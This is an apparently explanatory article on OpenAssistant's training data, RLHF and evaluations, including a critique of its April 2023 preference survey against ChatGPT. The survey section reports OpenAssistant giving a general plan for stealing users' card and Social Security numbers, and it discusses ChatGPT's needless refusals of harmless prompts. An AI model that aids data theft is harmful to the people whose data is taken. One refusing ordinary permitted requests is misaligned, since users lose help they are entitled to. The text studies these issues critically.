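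The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. The scores could therefore drift to extreme values, and the team sometimes added a penalty to prevent this. They judged a reward model by how often it gave the higher-ranked reply the higher score in pairs they had kept out of training.

### PPO and the mixed results of RLHF

For the last stage, Kilcher and colleagues used PPO, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, and ran it with trlx, a free software package. The SFT model wrote replies to some of the many prompts that volunteers hadn't answered, and the reward model scored the replies.

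They also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

reward = r(reply) − β × sum of ln(p/q)

For each token in the reply, p is its probability under the model in training, q is its probability under the original SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the SFT model gave it 0.3, ln(p/q) is about 0.69. Most tokens change much less than that, but the penalty adds up over a long reply. With β at 0.1, a 100-token reply with an average ln(p/q) of 0.05 would lose 0.5 points, more than half the gap between A and B in the table. The model therefore gains from drifting only if the reward model scores the new reply considerably higher.

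The RLHF version of LLaMA-30B did better than the SFT version in some tests but not in others. In the October 2023 version of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues suggest that this was because the volunteers had mostly ranked replies written by people, whereas the InstructGPT rankings compared the model's own replies.

This explanation is plausible. A reward model trained on human replies learns to distinguish volunteers' good answers from careless ones by faults such as typos or missing explanations. A language model rarely makes typos, but it may repeat itself or invent a source in fluent prose. The reward model would have seen few examples of those faults, so PPO could push the assistant towards replies that score higher without being better.

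The contrast with InstructGPT isn't absolute, because the volunteers also ranked some of OASST1's synthetic messages. The synthetic message that OpenAssistant gives as an example ranked first. But at most 12% of the assistant replies are synthetic.

OpenAssistant may also have had too few comparisons to train a good reward model, regardless of their source. OASST1's complete trees contain roughly 33,000 comparisons, counting three pairs of competing answers per tree. OpenAI's rankings yielded at least six comparisons per prompt, for a total of at least about 200,000.

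Kilcher and colleagues offered their explanation as a hypothesis and planned to test it with further rankings. The project probably never ran the test. It was still only planned in October, the month OpenAssistant closed, and the team had trained its Falcon and Llama 2 models with SFT alone.

### How much of the training data was human

In their abstract, Kilcher and colleagues present OpenAssistant as the first large and completely open assistant model "trained on human data". Most of the models were also trained on data other than the volunteers' conversations, much of it synthetic.

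The April Pythia model was trained on more than the volunteers' data. The training settings in OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant SFT-4 12B Model* include Alpaca, a synthetic dataset from Stanford, alongside that data. The team also started from a version of EleutherAI's Pythia that it had already trained for 2,000 steps on a mixture that included Alpaca, Code Alpaca, recipes, jokes, school maths and GPT4All, a collection of answers from gpt-3.5-turbo.

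In their paper, Kilcher and colleagues describe synthetic instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and GPT4All, as limited in complexity, creativity and quality. During data collection, they banned volunteers caught pasting answers from ChatGPT and deleted messages with telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Yet when OpenAssistant trained a later Pythia model on GPT4All, it found more than 1,800 entries with the phrase "as a language model" and added a filter only afterwards.

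For the second Falcon model, the settings in OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT MIX Model* give the size of each part of the mixture:

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant volunteers | 29,899 | 34% |
| Vicuna (chats with ChatGPT) | 16,963 | 19% |
| Dolly (written by employees of Databricks) | 14,250 | 16% |
| Code Alpaca | 9,510 | 11% |
| Questions and answers from Wikipedia | 9,434 | 11% |
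| School maths | 8,351 | 9% |

The volunteers supplied about a third of the 88,407 examples. Adding Dolly brings the share written mainly by people to about half. The examples differ in length, so the shares of text could be quite different. OpenAssistant also used Vicuna, Dolly, Code Alpaca and school maths in its seventh SFT version of LLaMA-30B.

Volunteers wrote a much smaller share of the training text for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. OpenAssistant first trained it on about 376 million tokens of other material, mostly synthetic instructions and code, then "polished" it with three passes over 5.3 million tokens of the best volunteer replies. The volunteers wrote only about 1.4% of the distinct text in these two stages. The last stage strongly affects a model's style, so their influence on how the assistant talks was probably larger than their share of the text. But most of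 what the model learned about coding must have come from elsewhere.

The team had practical reasons to mix in other data. Its first model had failed badly at maths and code, which several of the added datasets cover. But the mixing makes it hard to judge the quality of the volunteers' data. A strong result for the April Pythia model could be partly due to Alpaca or GPT4All, and through them to OpenAI's models. The Falcon model of 2 June is a better test because its published settings list only volunteer data.

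### Donated computers and the size of the job

Kilcher and colleagues thank Redmond AI, a company, for donating computing power for training, and Stability AI and Hugging Face for donating it for inference (running the finished models). Donors other than Redmond AI also helped with training. In OpenAssistant's *Pythia 12B SFT*, which documents an experiment on volunteer data from 10 February, a contributor reports using eight A100 processors on Stability AI's cluster and says the project "wouldn't be possible" without Stability's computers. Two laboratories at EPFL, a Swiss university, supported the training of the largest Llama 2 model.

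Fine-tuning processed far less text than the training of the base models. The April Pythia model would have processed about 49 million tokens if the team went through 30,000 volunteer threads, averaging 465 tokens each, three and a half times, as the model's name suggests. The June mixture had about that many threads, and the threads used for Llama 2 averaged that length. EleutherAI had trained Pythia on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 6,000 times as many.

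The same method gives about 38 million tokens for the first Falcon model, which trained for 560 steps of 144 threads each. For Llama 2, the three passes over the volunteers' replies come to 16 million tokens.

Training on the synthetic data took more computation than training on the volunteers' data. In the first stage of training a later Pythia model, OpenAssistant ran more than 12,500 steps, each with 128 examples of up to 2,048 tokens. That is about 3.3 billion tokens if every example was full length, and probably well under a billion if the examples were as short as the volunteers' threads. Even the higher figure is about 1% of the tokens used to pretrain Pythia.

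A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, eight A100s working at about 40% of their top speed could process the 49 million tokens in about an hour. The same machine would need about eight months to repeat Pythia's pretraining. Real runs take longer, and the estimate leaves out RLHF and the many trial versions, but it shows why a volunteer group could keep trying new base models.

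The volunteers couldn't have trained these models on their own computers. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 190 gigabytes for Pythia-12B, and the best consumer graphics cards of the time had 24 gigabytes. The Falcon settings suggest that the team used eight data-centre processors together, and they split the largest Llama 2 model across at least 32. Training needed these processors only for short periods, but the public chat service needed donated processors for as long as it stayed open.

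## The April 2023 preference study against ChatGPT

The paper that accompanied OpenAssistant's launch reported that people liked its answers almost as much as ChatGPT's. In an online survey, people who preferred one reply to the other chose the one from OpenAssistant's fine-tuned Pythia-12B 48.3% of the time and the one from gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, 51.7% of the time. Kilcher and colleagues put both numbers in the abstract and described OpenAssistant's replies as "comparably preferred".

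About half of OpenAssistant's winning votes came from six of the survey's 22 prompts, and gpt-3.5-turbo had refused, hedged or declined to play along on all six. On the other 16 prompts, OpenAssistant won about a third of the votes. This makes the overall result less remarkable than it would otherwise be for a 12-billion-parameter research model that a volunteer project had fine-tuned on donated computers.

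### How the survey worked

Kilcher and colleagues took the 22 prompts from the prompt lottery, the queue of opening prompts that volunteers had written but nobody had answered yet. Each model wrote one reply to each prompt. The survey hid the models' names, shuffled the order of the two replies and allowed ties. The organisers shared the survey on the project's Discord server and on social media.

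The study had 348 submissions containing 7,042 comparisons, or about 20 per submission, so some people must have skipped prompts. Voters called 16.4% of the comparisons ties, which leaves about 5,890 votes for one model or the other. Leaving out the ties made little difference to the result, since OpenAssistant's share would be 48.6% if each tie counted as half a win for each model.

Volunteers hadn't answered the prompts in the lottery, so the model couldn't have memorised their answers during training. But the same community had written OpenAssistant's training prompts, so the survey tested the model on requests similar to those in its training data. The survey's prompts included requests for a Python program that draws a bar graph, the origin of the word "barn", tips for a successful YouTube channel and the reason spaceships in science fiction have such large engines.

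Krohn noted that the draft paper's examples were all in English. The study therefore provides no evidence about Spanish, the second-largest language in the volunteers' data.

Chance also played some part in the results because each model gave only one reply per prompt. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the bar graph program might have worked better or worse. Collecting several replies to each prompt would have evened out these differences but made the survey longer.

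### Whether voters could recognise the models

People who followed OpenAssistant on Discord or social media were more likely than most to want it to succeed. Hiding the models' names would prevent this bias only if voters couldn't recognize the models by their writing, and they probably often could.

gpt-3.5-turbo used the phrase "As an AI language model" in its replies to at least three of the prompts. By April 2023 many people associated the phrase with ChatGPT, including the organisers, who had searched the volunteers' messages for similar wording to find answers pasted from ChatGPT.

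One prompt told the model to be a regular human and describe its daily life. In the published replies, OpenAssistant's begins "I am Open Assistant!" and ChatGPT's also includes its name. Unless the organisers edited these replies for the survey, respondents could tell which model wrote each one even though the names were hidden.

There is no evidence that voters deliberately favoured OpenAssistant, and some may have favoured ChatGPT because they trusted it more. But the survey can't rule out bias. Recruiting voters with no connection to the project would have made the result more convincing.

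### The six prompts behind half the wins

The win rate varied greatly between prompts. OpenAssistant won 72% to 95% of the votes on each of four prompts where gpt-3.5-turbo refused or hedged. The prompts were about a bomb, a rating of painkillers, a street fight and a ritual for summoning spirits.

Two more prompts had similarly lopsided results. One asked how to use "ethical hacking" to get credit card and Social Security numbers from users of services such as Google's or Apple's. gpt-3.5-turbo refused and called the idea illegal and unethical. The other was the request to be a regular human. gpt-3.5-turbo answered that, as a language model, it didn't have a daily life in the traditional sense. This didn't do what the user had asked, though it wasn't a refusal on safety grounds. OpenAssistant oddly introduced itself as a chatbot and then said that, as a regular human, it went to classes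 and spent time with friends and family.

Excluding these prompts from the study's totals lowers OpenAssistant's win rate considerably. Kilcher and colleagues didn't publish this calculation, which uses their vote counts.

| Prompts included | Votes for OpenAssistant | Votes for either model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | about 2,840 | about 5,890 | 48.3% |
| Without the first four | 1,890 | 4,716 | 40.1% |
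| Without all six | 1,415 | 4,142 | 34.2% |

The totals in the study's table differ slightly from those in its text, so the recalculated figures could be off by a few votes, far too few to change the pattern.

The headline result therefore depends on how often gpt-3.5-turbo refused or sidestepped a request. The six prompts received about 30% of the votes, and OpenAssistant won about 82% of those and about 34% of the rest. If such requests made up only 10% of what people ask, and both win rates stayed the same, OpenAssistant's overall win rate would be 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 34%, or about 39%. If they made up 5%, it would be just under 37%.

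Nobody knows what share of ordinary users' prompts are of this kind, but nearly 30% seems high, especially since the project's guidelines told volunteers not to write requests that an assistant could only refuse. With just 22 prompts, a few more or fewer of this kind would have noticeably changed the headline result.

The 34% figure is not OpenAssistant's real win rate, though, because any model looks worse without the prompts it won by the widest margins, and the recalculation keeps the prompts that OpenAssistant lost badly. The better reason to separate the six prompts is how gpt-3.5-turbo responded to them, regardless of the votes. With those prompts excluded, the figure roughly measures how the models compare when both try to do the task, but someone choosing a chatbot also cares whether it will try.

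### Needless refusals and dangerous answers

Voters had good reason to mark gpt-3.5-turbo down for some of its refusals, most clearly on the question about summoning spirits. It declined to give instructions or advice on occult practices and recommended qualified professionals "in matters of spiritual practice". OpenAssistant answered in a few sentences that such rituals vary by culture and religion and typically involve offerings, and perhaps chanting, candles or drums.

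Krohn defends OpenAssistant's answer by arguing that rituals and religious worldviews are part of cultural history and still matter in many cultures. Krohn thinks the example shows why people should be able to get language models from several sources, since otherwise a single provider's preferences will decide which questions are acceptable. This is a fair point, since an encyclopedia would answer the question and it's hard to see whom the answer could harm. Pretending to be a regular human for a few sentences is harmless too.

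OpenAssistant responded to the hacking prompt with a general plan for getting into a company's systems and taking its users' data. It added that the reader should act legally and be prepared for legal consequences, although the request was for help with something illegal. The answer also seems to go against the project's guidelines, which prohibited content that encouraged violating other people's rights. Voters still preferred it to ChatGPT's refusal.

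Some of them may have judged the plan too vague to be dangerous. Others may have disliked being lectured, or enjoyed seeing a chatbot answer a question that ChatGPT wouldn't. The survey recorded only which reply people preferred, so its results can't be used to tell these reasons apart.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024), an evaluation of how well models follow instructions, criticises this kind of single vote for the better response. It scores responses separately on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The survey counted OpenAssistant's hacking reply only as a win, whereas separate scores might show readers that it did well on completeness and badly on harmlessness.

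The prompts about a bomb, painkillers and a street fight also need to be judged individually. Refusing to help with a bomb is usually right, but someone who asks about painkillers may need a plain answer with a warning, and someone who asks about a street fight could be worried about self-defence. All three prompts added to OpenAssistant's win rate in the same way as the harmless question about spirits.

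A vote also reflects the interests of the person asking, or of a voter imagining themselves in that position, while the people whose card numbers might be stolen don't get a vote. Developers train reward models on the same kind of preference, so if most raters preferred the hacking plan to the refusal, RLHF would push the assistant towards giving such plans.

### Where gpt-3.5-turbo did better

OpenAssistant lost heavily on code and on requests for detailed advice, and its bar graph program shows one reason. The user wanted a program that asks for data and then displays it. OpenAssistant's code has a comment about asking the user for data, but it never does so. It draws the first of two fixed lists of three numbers and ignores the second. gpt-3.5-turbo's program asks for labels and values and plots them.

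OpenAssistant's advice was often less specific than gpt-3.5-turbo's. For someone learning Russian, gpt-3.5-turbo named seven apps, courses, books and podcasts, while OpenAssistant's suggestions included joining online communities, recording your own voice and being patient. On making money from a YouTube channel, gpt-3.5-turbo gave the thresholds of 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours watched within 12 months. OpenAssistant recommended ads, sponsorships and product integrations in general terms.

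Several of OpenAssistant's answers were also wrong in ways that a casual reader could miss. One traced "barn" to an Old English word of the same spelling that meant a shelter of wood and thatch. The word actually comes from *bereærn*, "barley house", the origin gpt-3.5-turbo gave. Another correctly credited "meme" to Richard Dawkins and *The Selfish Gene*, with the right year, but added a theory that the word comes from the Kikongo language. Dawkins explained in the book that he coined it from a Greek root.

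The spaceship question is harder to score. OpenAssistant claimed that the engine has to counteract the ship's weight, which would otherwise slow it down, but far from any planet, a ship with its engine off keeps moving at the same speed. gpt-3.5-turbo correctly said that a ship needs propulsion to accelerate or change direction. Neither model gave the main reason a massive ship needs massive engines, though, which is that more mass needs more thrust for the same acceleration. OpenAssistant's reply was also about three times as long, and a voter who didn't know the physics might have mistaken the length for thoroughness.

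Voters had to know the facts or look them up to penalise these mistakes. Checking the answers to 22 prompts takes a lot of time in an unpaid survey, so some wrong answers probably won votes because they sounded plausible. Researchers soon raised the same concern about other open chatbots, whose style could mislead raters.

### What "93.5% as preferable" means

Kilcher and colleagues also divided 48.3 by 51.7 to describe OpenAssistant's replies as 93.5% as preferable as gpt-3.5-turbo's. The same calculation gives about 67% without the first four prompts and about 52% without all six.

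The ratio compares the number of wins, so it doesn't mean that OpenAssistant was 93.5% as good as ChatGPT. If one model's replies were always slightly better and voters always noticed, it would win every vote, and the other would be 0% as preferable despite being almost as good. Two models could also tie whether both were excellent or both were terrible. Stanford CRFM makes the general point that relative scores don't measure the absolute quality of a response.

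### Why the margin of error was too small

Kilcher and colleagues gave the win rate a margin of error of 1.28 percentage points. The standard formula for independent votes produces exactly this figure:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the win rate, 0.483, and n is the number of votes for either model, about 5,890. The square root is about 0.0065, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0128, or 1.28 percentage points.

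The formula treats every vote as separate evidence about the two models, but in the survey an average of about 270 voters chose between the same two replies to each prompt. When gpt-3.5-turbo refused to discuss spirits, everyone who voted on that prompt was reacting to the same refusal. Their votes measure very precisely what they thought of that pair of replies, but give much less information about how the models would compare on a new prompt.

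Tripling the number of votes would have cut the calculated margin of error to about 0.7 points, but the survey would still have covered only 22 prompts.

A more realistic calculation treats the prompts as the sample. Averaging OpenAssistant's win rates on each prompt gives roughly 48%, plus or minus 12 points, with the margin based on how widely the rates vary. This figure is also recalculated from the study's vote counts. It covers 20 of the 22 prompts because separate counts are missing for the meme prompt and one about a king.

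The wider range, about 36% to 60%, is compatible with OpenAssistant being clearly worse than gpt-3.5-turbo, about equal or somewhat better. It is so wide because the win rates typically differed from their average by more than 25 points. For judging the models in general, the nearly 5,900 votes gave only as much precision as about 67 independent votes, each on a different prompt.

The margin of error may be even larger than 12 points. The calculation assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of what people ask a chatbot, but they came from one community's queue. It also doesn't correct for a shared bias among the voters. If they leaned towards OpenAssistant, its win rate would rise on many prompts without varying more from prompt to prompt.

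A survey of the same size could have produced a much more reliable result. With about 7,000 comparisons, the organisers could have used 700 prompts and collected ten votes on each, and each person would still have judged about 20 prompts. The organisers already had tens of thousands of unanswered prompts, although generating and checking 700 replies would have taken more work.

### What the study could show about the volunteers' data

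In their April abstract, Kilcher and colleagues said the model demonstrated how effective the volunteers' dataset was. The survey couldn't show this on its own, because the Pythia model had also been trained on Alpaca and GPT4All, whose answers came from OpenAI's models. To some extent, the survey compared gpt-3.5-turbo with a model that had learned from it.

Testing the dataset would have required at least one more model in the survey. The team could have fine-tuned one copy of Pythia-12B on the volunteers' conversations alone and another on Alpaca alone, then included both. If the first had done much better, the volunteers' conversations would have been the likely reason.

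The volunteers probably influenced how readily the model answered risky questions. Their guidelines favoured warnings over refusals, and the hacking reply fits that pattern, giving dangerous advice alongside warnings. But this is a guess based on a few examples.

### The criticism in April and the October revision

Critics noticed the main weaknesses while the paper was still a draft. Krohn attributed part of the result to OpenAssistant censoring less than ChatGPT, and wrote that leaving out some unusually favourable prompts would lower the figure to about 40%, which matches the win rate without the first four prompts. Krohn still considered 40% a strong result, which seems reasonable given how small the project was compared with OpenAI.

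Jeremy Howard, the AI researcher who founded fast.ai, was among those who objected on Twitter to the claim that OpenAssistant was the first complete open-source chat model able to compete with gpt-3.5-turbo. Krohn agreed that the claim was probably a bit exaggerated, and reported that one of the main developers had said the evaluation covered only human preferences. No scientific evaluation of the model's capabilities was available at the time.

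The survey recorded a narrow loss for OpenAssistant, but Krohn wrote that users preferred its answers to gpt-3.5-turbo's "by 48.3 percent", which sounds like a large lead.

In October 2023, Kilcher and colleagues revised the paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and dropped the study and the claim based on it without explaining why in the new version. In the new abstract, they say that models trained on the volunteers' data consistently improve on their base models in standard benchmarks. This claim is more modest, because a model can improve on its base and still be far behind ChatGPT. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge large gaps between open models and ChatGPT on some of the benchmarks.

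The new version keeps only anecdotal evidence about what people liked. Kilcher and colleagues write that users found OpenAssistant's models less robotic and more human-sounding than commercial ones, and praised their creative writing, conversational messages and social media posts. This partly fits the survey, since flat refusals in ChatGPT's standard wording sound robotic. The anecdotes don't show how many users felt this way or which models they had tried.

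Kilcher and colleagues also made a small comparison of political leanings. They gave a model trained on the volunteers' data some of the tests that an earlier study had used on ChatGPT, sampled several answers to each question and used the most common one. The model's results looked more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's. Krohn adds that the results included conservative and libertarian opinions. The team called the comparison very preliminary, partly because researchers hadn't agreed on how to run such tests.

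Copies of the April abstract stayed online after the revision, so readers could still see the 48.3% figure without learning that the published paper no longer contained it.

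## Benchmark and rating comparisons after the release

Most evaluations after the April survey put OpenAssistant's models well behind gpt-3.5-turbo. In Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous chatbots, ratings from May to November 2023 imply that the Pythia model would have won about 22% of votes against gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with 48.3% in the project's own survey. The larger models came closer, and a language-model judge rated one of them above ChatGPT, but that rating is weak evidence.

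These scores are only of historical interest now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo 213th of 247 models on its page *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)*. The model ranked third of 12 when it came out.

### The four measures in the October paper

In the October 2023 version of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues report scores on four measures. Til Jasper Ullrich ran the tests for them with FastEval, a free evaluation package.

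The first measure is the average score on seven standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and school science. The questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would score about 36 out of 100. The tests also work for base models, because the software only checks which option the model gives the highest probability.

The second is an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. A language model judges which of two chatbots gave the better reply, and the software turns the wins and losses into ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts how often A would beat B:

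probability that A wins = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead raises that to about 76%. Ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable, because each rating depends on which models took part.

OpenAI Evals, the third measure, is a broad collection of tests that OpenAI released with GPT-4 and invited the public to extend. The fourth, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems. The model writes a short program from each description, and the score is the share that work.

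| Model | Seven tests | Judge's Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-12B, base model | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia-12B, eighth SFT version | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon-40B, base model | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon-40B, volunteer data only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B, mixed data | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
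| LLaMA-65B, base model | 67.24 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA-30B, SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-30B, RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

ChatGPT has scores on three of the measures, and an OpenAssistant model came close to it only on the judge's Elo rating. On OpenAI Evals, the best OpenAssistant model scored 0.52 and ChatGPT scored 0.87. On HumanEval, the best OpenAssistant model solved about 33 of the 164 problems, and gpt-3.5-turbo solved about 118.

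### How Falcon could beat ChatGPT and fail at code

The Falcon model trained only on volunteer data led gpt-3.5-turbo by 82 points in the judge's Elo ratings, which implies that it would win about 62% of comparisons between the two. But it solved only about 15 of the programming problems, slightly fewer than a Pythia model less than a third of its size.

On HumanEval, a program with one wrong line usually fails, however well the model explains it. A judge comparing two open-ended answers may reward detail and a friendly tone without noticing an error. The Falcon model had learned only from the replies that volunteers ranked highest, which prepared it well to write answers that people like but not to program.

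The other Falcon model's results fit this explanation. OpenAssistant trained it on extra data, including code and school maths, and it scored higher than the volunteer-only model on both OpenAI Evals and HumanEval. But its Elo rating was 139 points lower, which implies that the judge would prefer the volunteer-only model about 69% of the time. Perhaps the added datasets, some of which have terse answers, made it less chatty.

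Kilcher and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the inconsistent rankings. The models may really have had different abilities, as the two Falcon versions suggest, or automatic evaluation may be unsuitable for language models. There is also good evidence for the second, at least when another language model does the scoring.

Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* used GPT-4 to compare answers from four chatbots with answers from trained people. GPT-4 rated the human answers below those of three of the chatbots, including OpenAssistant's Pythia model. When asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, the human answered "Fiction". Koala, a chatbot from the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a paragraph that wrongly described the novel's heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love with her. GPT-4 strongly preferred Koala's answer and called it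 more "detailed and accurate".

GPT-4's ratings correlated less closely with those of paid human raters on code (0.33) than on brainstorming (0.60). GPT-4 also tended to favour whichever answer came first. When Hugging Face asked it to correct for this, OpenAssistant's rating rose from 985 to 1075, moving it from third place to second.

Adding one sentence to the judge's instructions caused that 90-point change, which is larger than Falcon's lead over gpt-3.5-turbo. The two tests used different models and prompts, so Falcon's lead may still reflect a real preference by the judge. But that lead isn't good evidence that people would have preferred Falcon to ChatGPT.

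### Whether the models improved on their base models

Kilcher and colleagues scored the base models only on the average of the seven tests, so the October abstract's claim of consistent gains over those models is based on that average.

Pythia's score barely changed, falling from 60.33 to 60.28. Falcon's rose from 72.29 to 74.04 with volunteer data alone and to 74.40 with mixed data. The table compares the fine-tuned LLaMA-30B models with the larger LLaMA-65B, which they beat by 0.8 points with SFT and 1.3 with RLHF.

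Kilcher and colleagues reasonably point out that the larger baseline should be harder to beat, but the claim is about how much a model improves on its own base, and the table has no score for the LLaMA-30B base model. Of the three models, only Falcon directly supports the claim. The gain of 1.75 points with volunteer data alone is also the only result in the table that clearly comes from the volunteers' work, since the other models were trained on other data as well.

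Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison in *INSTRUCTEVAL*, although with different tests. They scored OpenAssistant's LLaMA-30B and measured the change from its base model.

| Test | OpenAssistant LLaMA-30B | Change from base model | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 56.9 | −0.9 | 70.0 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 39.2 | −0.1 | 49.5 |
| Reading with arithmetic | 46.0 | +0.6 | 64.1 |
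| "What if" questions about cause and effect | 67.2 | −1.4 | 90.5 |
| HumanEval | 23.1 | +9.1 | 48.1 |
| Average | 46.5 | +1.5 | 64.5 |

Chia and colleagues list the change on the cause-and-effect test as a gain of 1.4. It is corrected here to a loss of 1.4, the only reading that fits both their average and the base score implied by the results of another model built on LLaMA-30B.

Nearly all of the improvement was in programming. Chia and colleagues name only the volunteers' conversations as the model's training data, but OpenAssistant had added Code Alpaca, a synthetic programming dataset, to at least one version of LLaMA-30B. That could explain much of the gain. Fine-tuning hardly changed the scores on the other four tests, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond and adds little knowledge.

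ChatGPT's HumanEval score was 48.1% in this comparison and 72% in the October paper. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from the version of ChatGPT, the prompts or the scoring. OpenAssistant's LLaMA-30B solved about half as many problems as ChatGPT in one test and just over a quarter as many in the other.

### What RLHF changed in LLaMA-30B

In the October table, the RLHF version of LLaMA-30B scored half a point higher than the SFT version on the seven tests and almost the same on OpenAI Evals. It solved about eight fewer programming problems, a difference small enough to be chance. The clearest change was an 89-point increase in the judge's Elo rating, which implies that the judge would prefer the RLHF version about 63% of the time.

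AlpacaEval, a second test with a language-model judge, gave similar results. On this leaderboard, GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists win rates of 55.0% for OpenAssistant's SFT version, 66.5% for the RLHF version and 89.4% for ChatGPT.

RLHF seems to have made the answers more appealing to a judge without making the model better at tests with right and wrong answers. This is a plausible result of training on preferences, even if the volunteers' rankings of mostly human-written replies weren't ideal for the purpose. But judges also tend to prefer longer answers. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when the lengths clearly differed, the leaderboard's GPT-4 judge picked the longer answer 68% of the time and human raters did so 64% of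 the time. If RLHF made the replies longer, some of the gain could be due to length.

*AlpacaEval* also gives results from two other judges, and ChatGPT's lead over OpenAssistant depends heavily on the judge. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of human raters, followed by each model's win rate against text-davinci-003.

| Judge | Agreement with people | OpenAssistant RLHF | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's lead |
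|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 66.5% | 86.1% | 19.6 points |
| Claude | 65.5% | 57.3% | 67.7% | 10.4 points |
| ChatGPT | 60.0% | 62.0% | 66.1% | 4.1 points |

The lead is smallest with the judge that agreed least with people. A judge that often chooses almost at random pushes every win rate towards 50%, which can make a weak model look close to a strong one. The larger gap in GPT-4's judgments is therefore probably more accurate. GPT-4's agreement with people, at 69.2%, is also slightly higher than a single human rater's 65.7%, so it still has some use as a judge despite its biases.

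### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Human votes gave a clearer result for the Pythia model. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) describe a site that their research group, LMSYS, opened in late April. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

OpenAssistant's survey had drawn both its prompts and its voters from the project's own community. Arena voters wrote their own prompts, and the Arena had no such connection to OpenAssistant, although LMSYS, which ran it, entered its own chatbot, Vicuna.

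OpenAssistant's Pythia model ranked third of nine in the first week of LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, which did not yet include any proprietary models. It dropped to seventh of 13 in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) and 13th of 17 in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023). It ranked 30th of the 35 models with an Arena rating in a copy of the November table, *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023).

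| Date in 2023 | OpenAssistant Pythia | Place | gpt-3.5-turbo | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 1065 | 3rd of 9 | – | – |
| 8 May | 928 | 7th of 13 | 1155 | 21% |
| 22 May | 921 | 13th of 17 | 1143 | 22% |
| 8 November | 890 | 30th of 35 | 1109 | 22% |

The last column uses the Elo formula. Zheng and colleagues found that win rates predicted this way matched the actual votes relatively well.

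The first drop in OpenAssistant's rating was partly due to stronger competition. LMSYS notes that all the open models lost points when GPT-4, Claude and gpt-3.5-turbo arrived, because they lost many of their comparisons with these models. But OpenAssistant lost 137 points that week, while Vicuna lost 86 and Koala 60. The first table was based on only 4,700 votes across nine models, so OpenAssistant's initial rating may have been high by chance.

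After that, the model's rating stayed between 219 and 227 points below gpt-3.5-turbo's. Its rank fell mainly because LMSYS kept adding better models. By December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) described newer open models, such as Yi-34B-Chat, as close to GPT-3.5.

A win rate of about 22% is well below the 34% that OpenAssistant got in the survey even after excluding the six prompts that gpt-3.5-turbo refused or sidestepped. The different prompts or the different voters could explain the remaining gap.

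Arena voters also disliked refusals. LMSYS estimated that PaLM 2, a Google model, lost about 21% of its comparisons because it refused to answer, and warned that casual users mark down a refusal more than a subtle error. This dislike of refusals should have helped OpenAssistant against gpt-3.5-turbo, as it did in the survey, but it wasn't nearly enough to make up for OpenAssistant's weaker answers to the prompts that Arena visitors chose.

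OpenAssistant's larger models had no Arena ratings in the November table, so the Arena result doesn't apply to them. For a rough comparison, LMSYS also used MT-bench, in which GPT-4 marks a model's answers to a set of questions out of ten. The Pythia model scored 4.32 in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). The *leaderboard table 20231108* lists OpenAssistant's LLaMA-30B at 6.41 and gpt-3.5-turbo at 7.94.

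The base model probably explains most of the gap between the two OpenAssistant versions. On the MMLU exam questions, where random guessing would score 25%, the Pythia version scored 27% and the LLaMA version 56%. The volunteers' examples couldn't supply the general knowledge that Pythia lacked.

### Ratings by paid workers

Paid workers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, also rated the Pythia model for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had collected 327 human-written prompts, 25 of them about code, from an existing test set and through discussions with data vendors. For each prompt, the workers compared the replies of four open chatbots in pairs, judging helpfulness and truthfulness on an eight-point scale. In the OpenAssistant survey, people had chosen only which reply they preferred.

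| Model | Elo from paid workers | Elo from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 1140 | 1134 |
| Koala-13B | 1073 | 1082 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia-12B | 986 | 972 |
| Dolly-12B | 802 | 812 |

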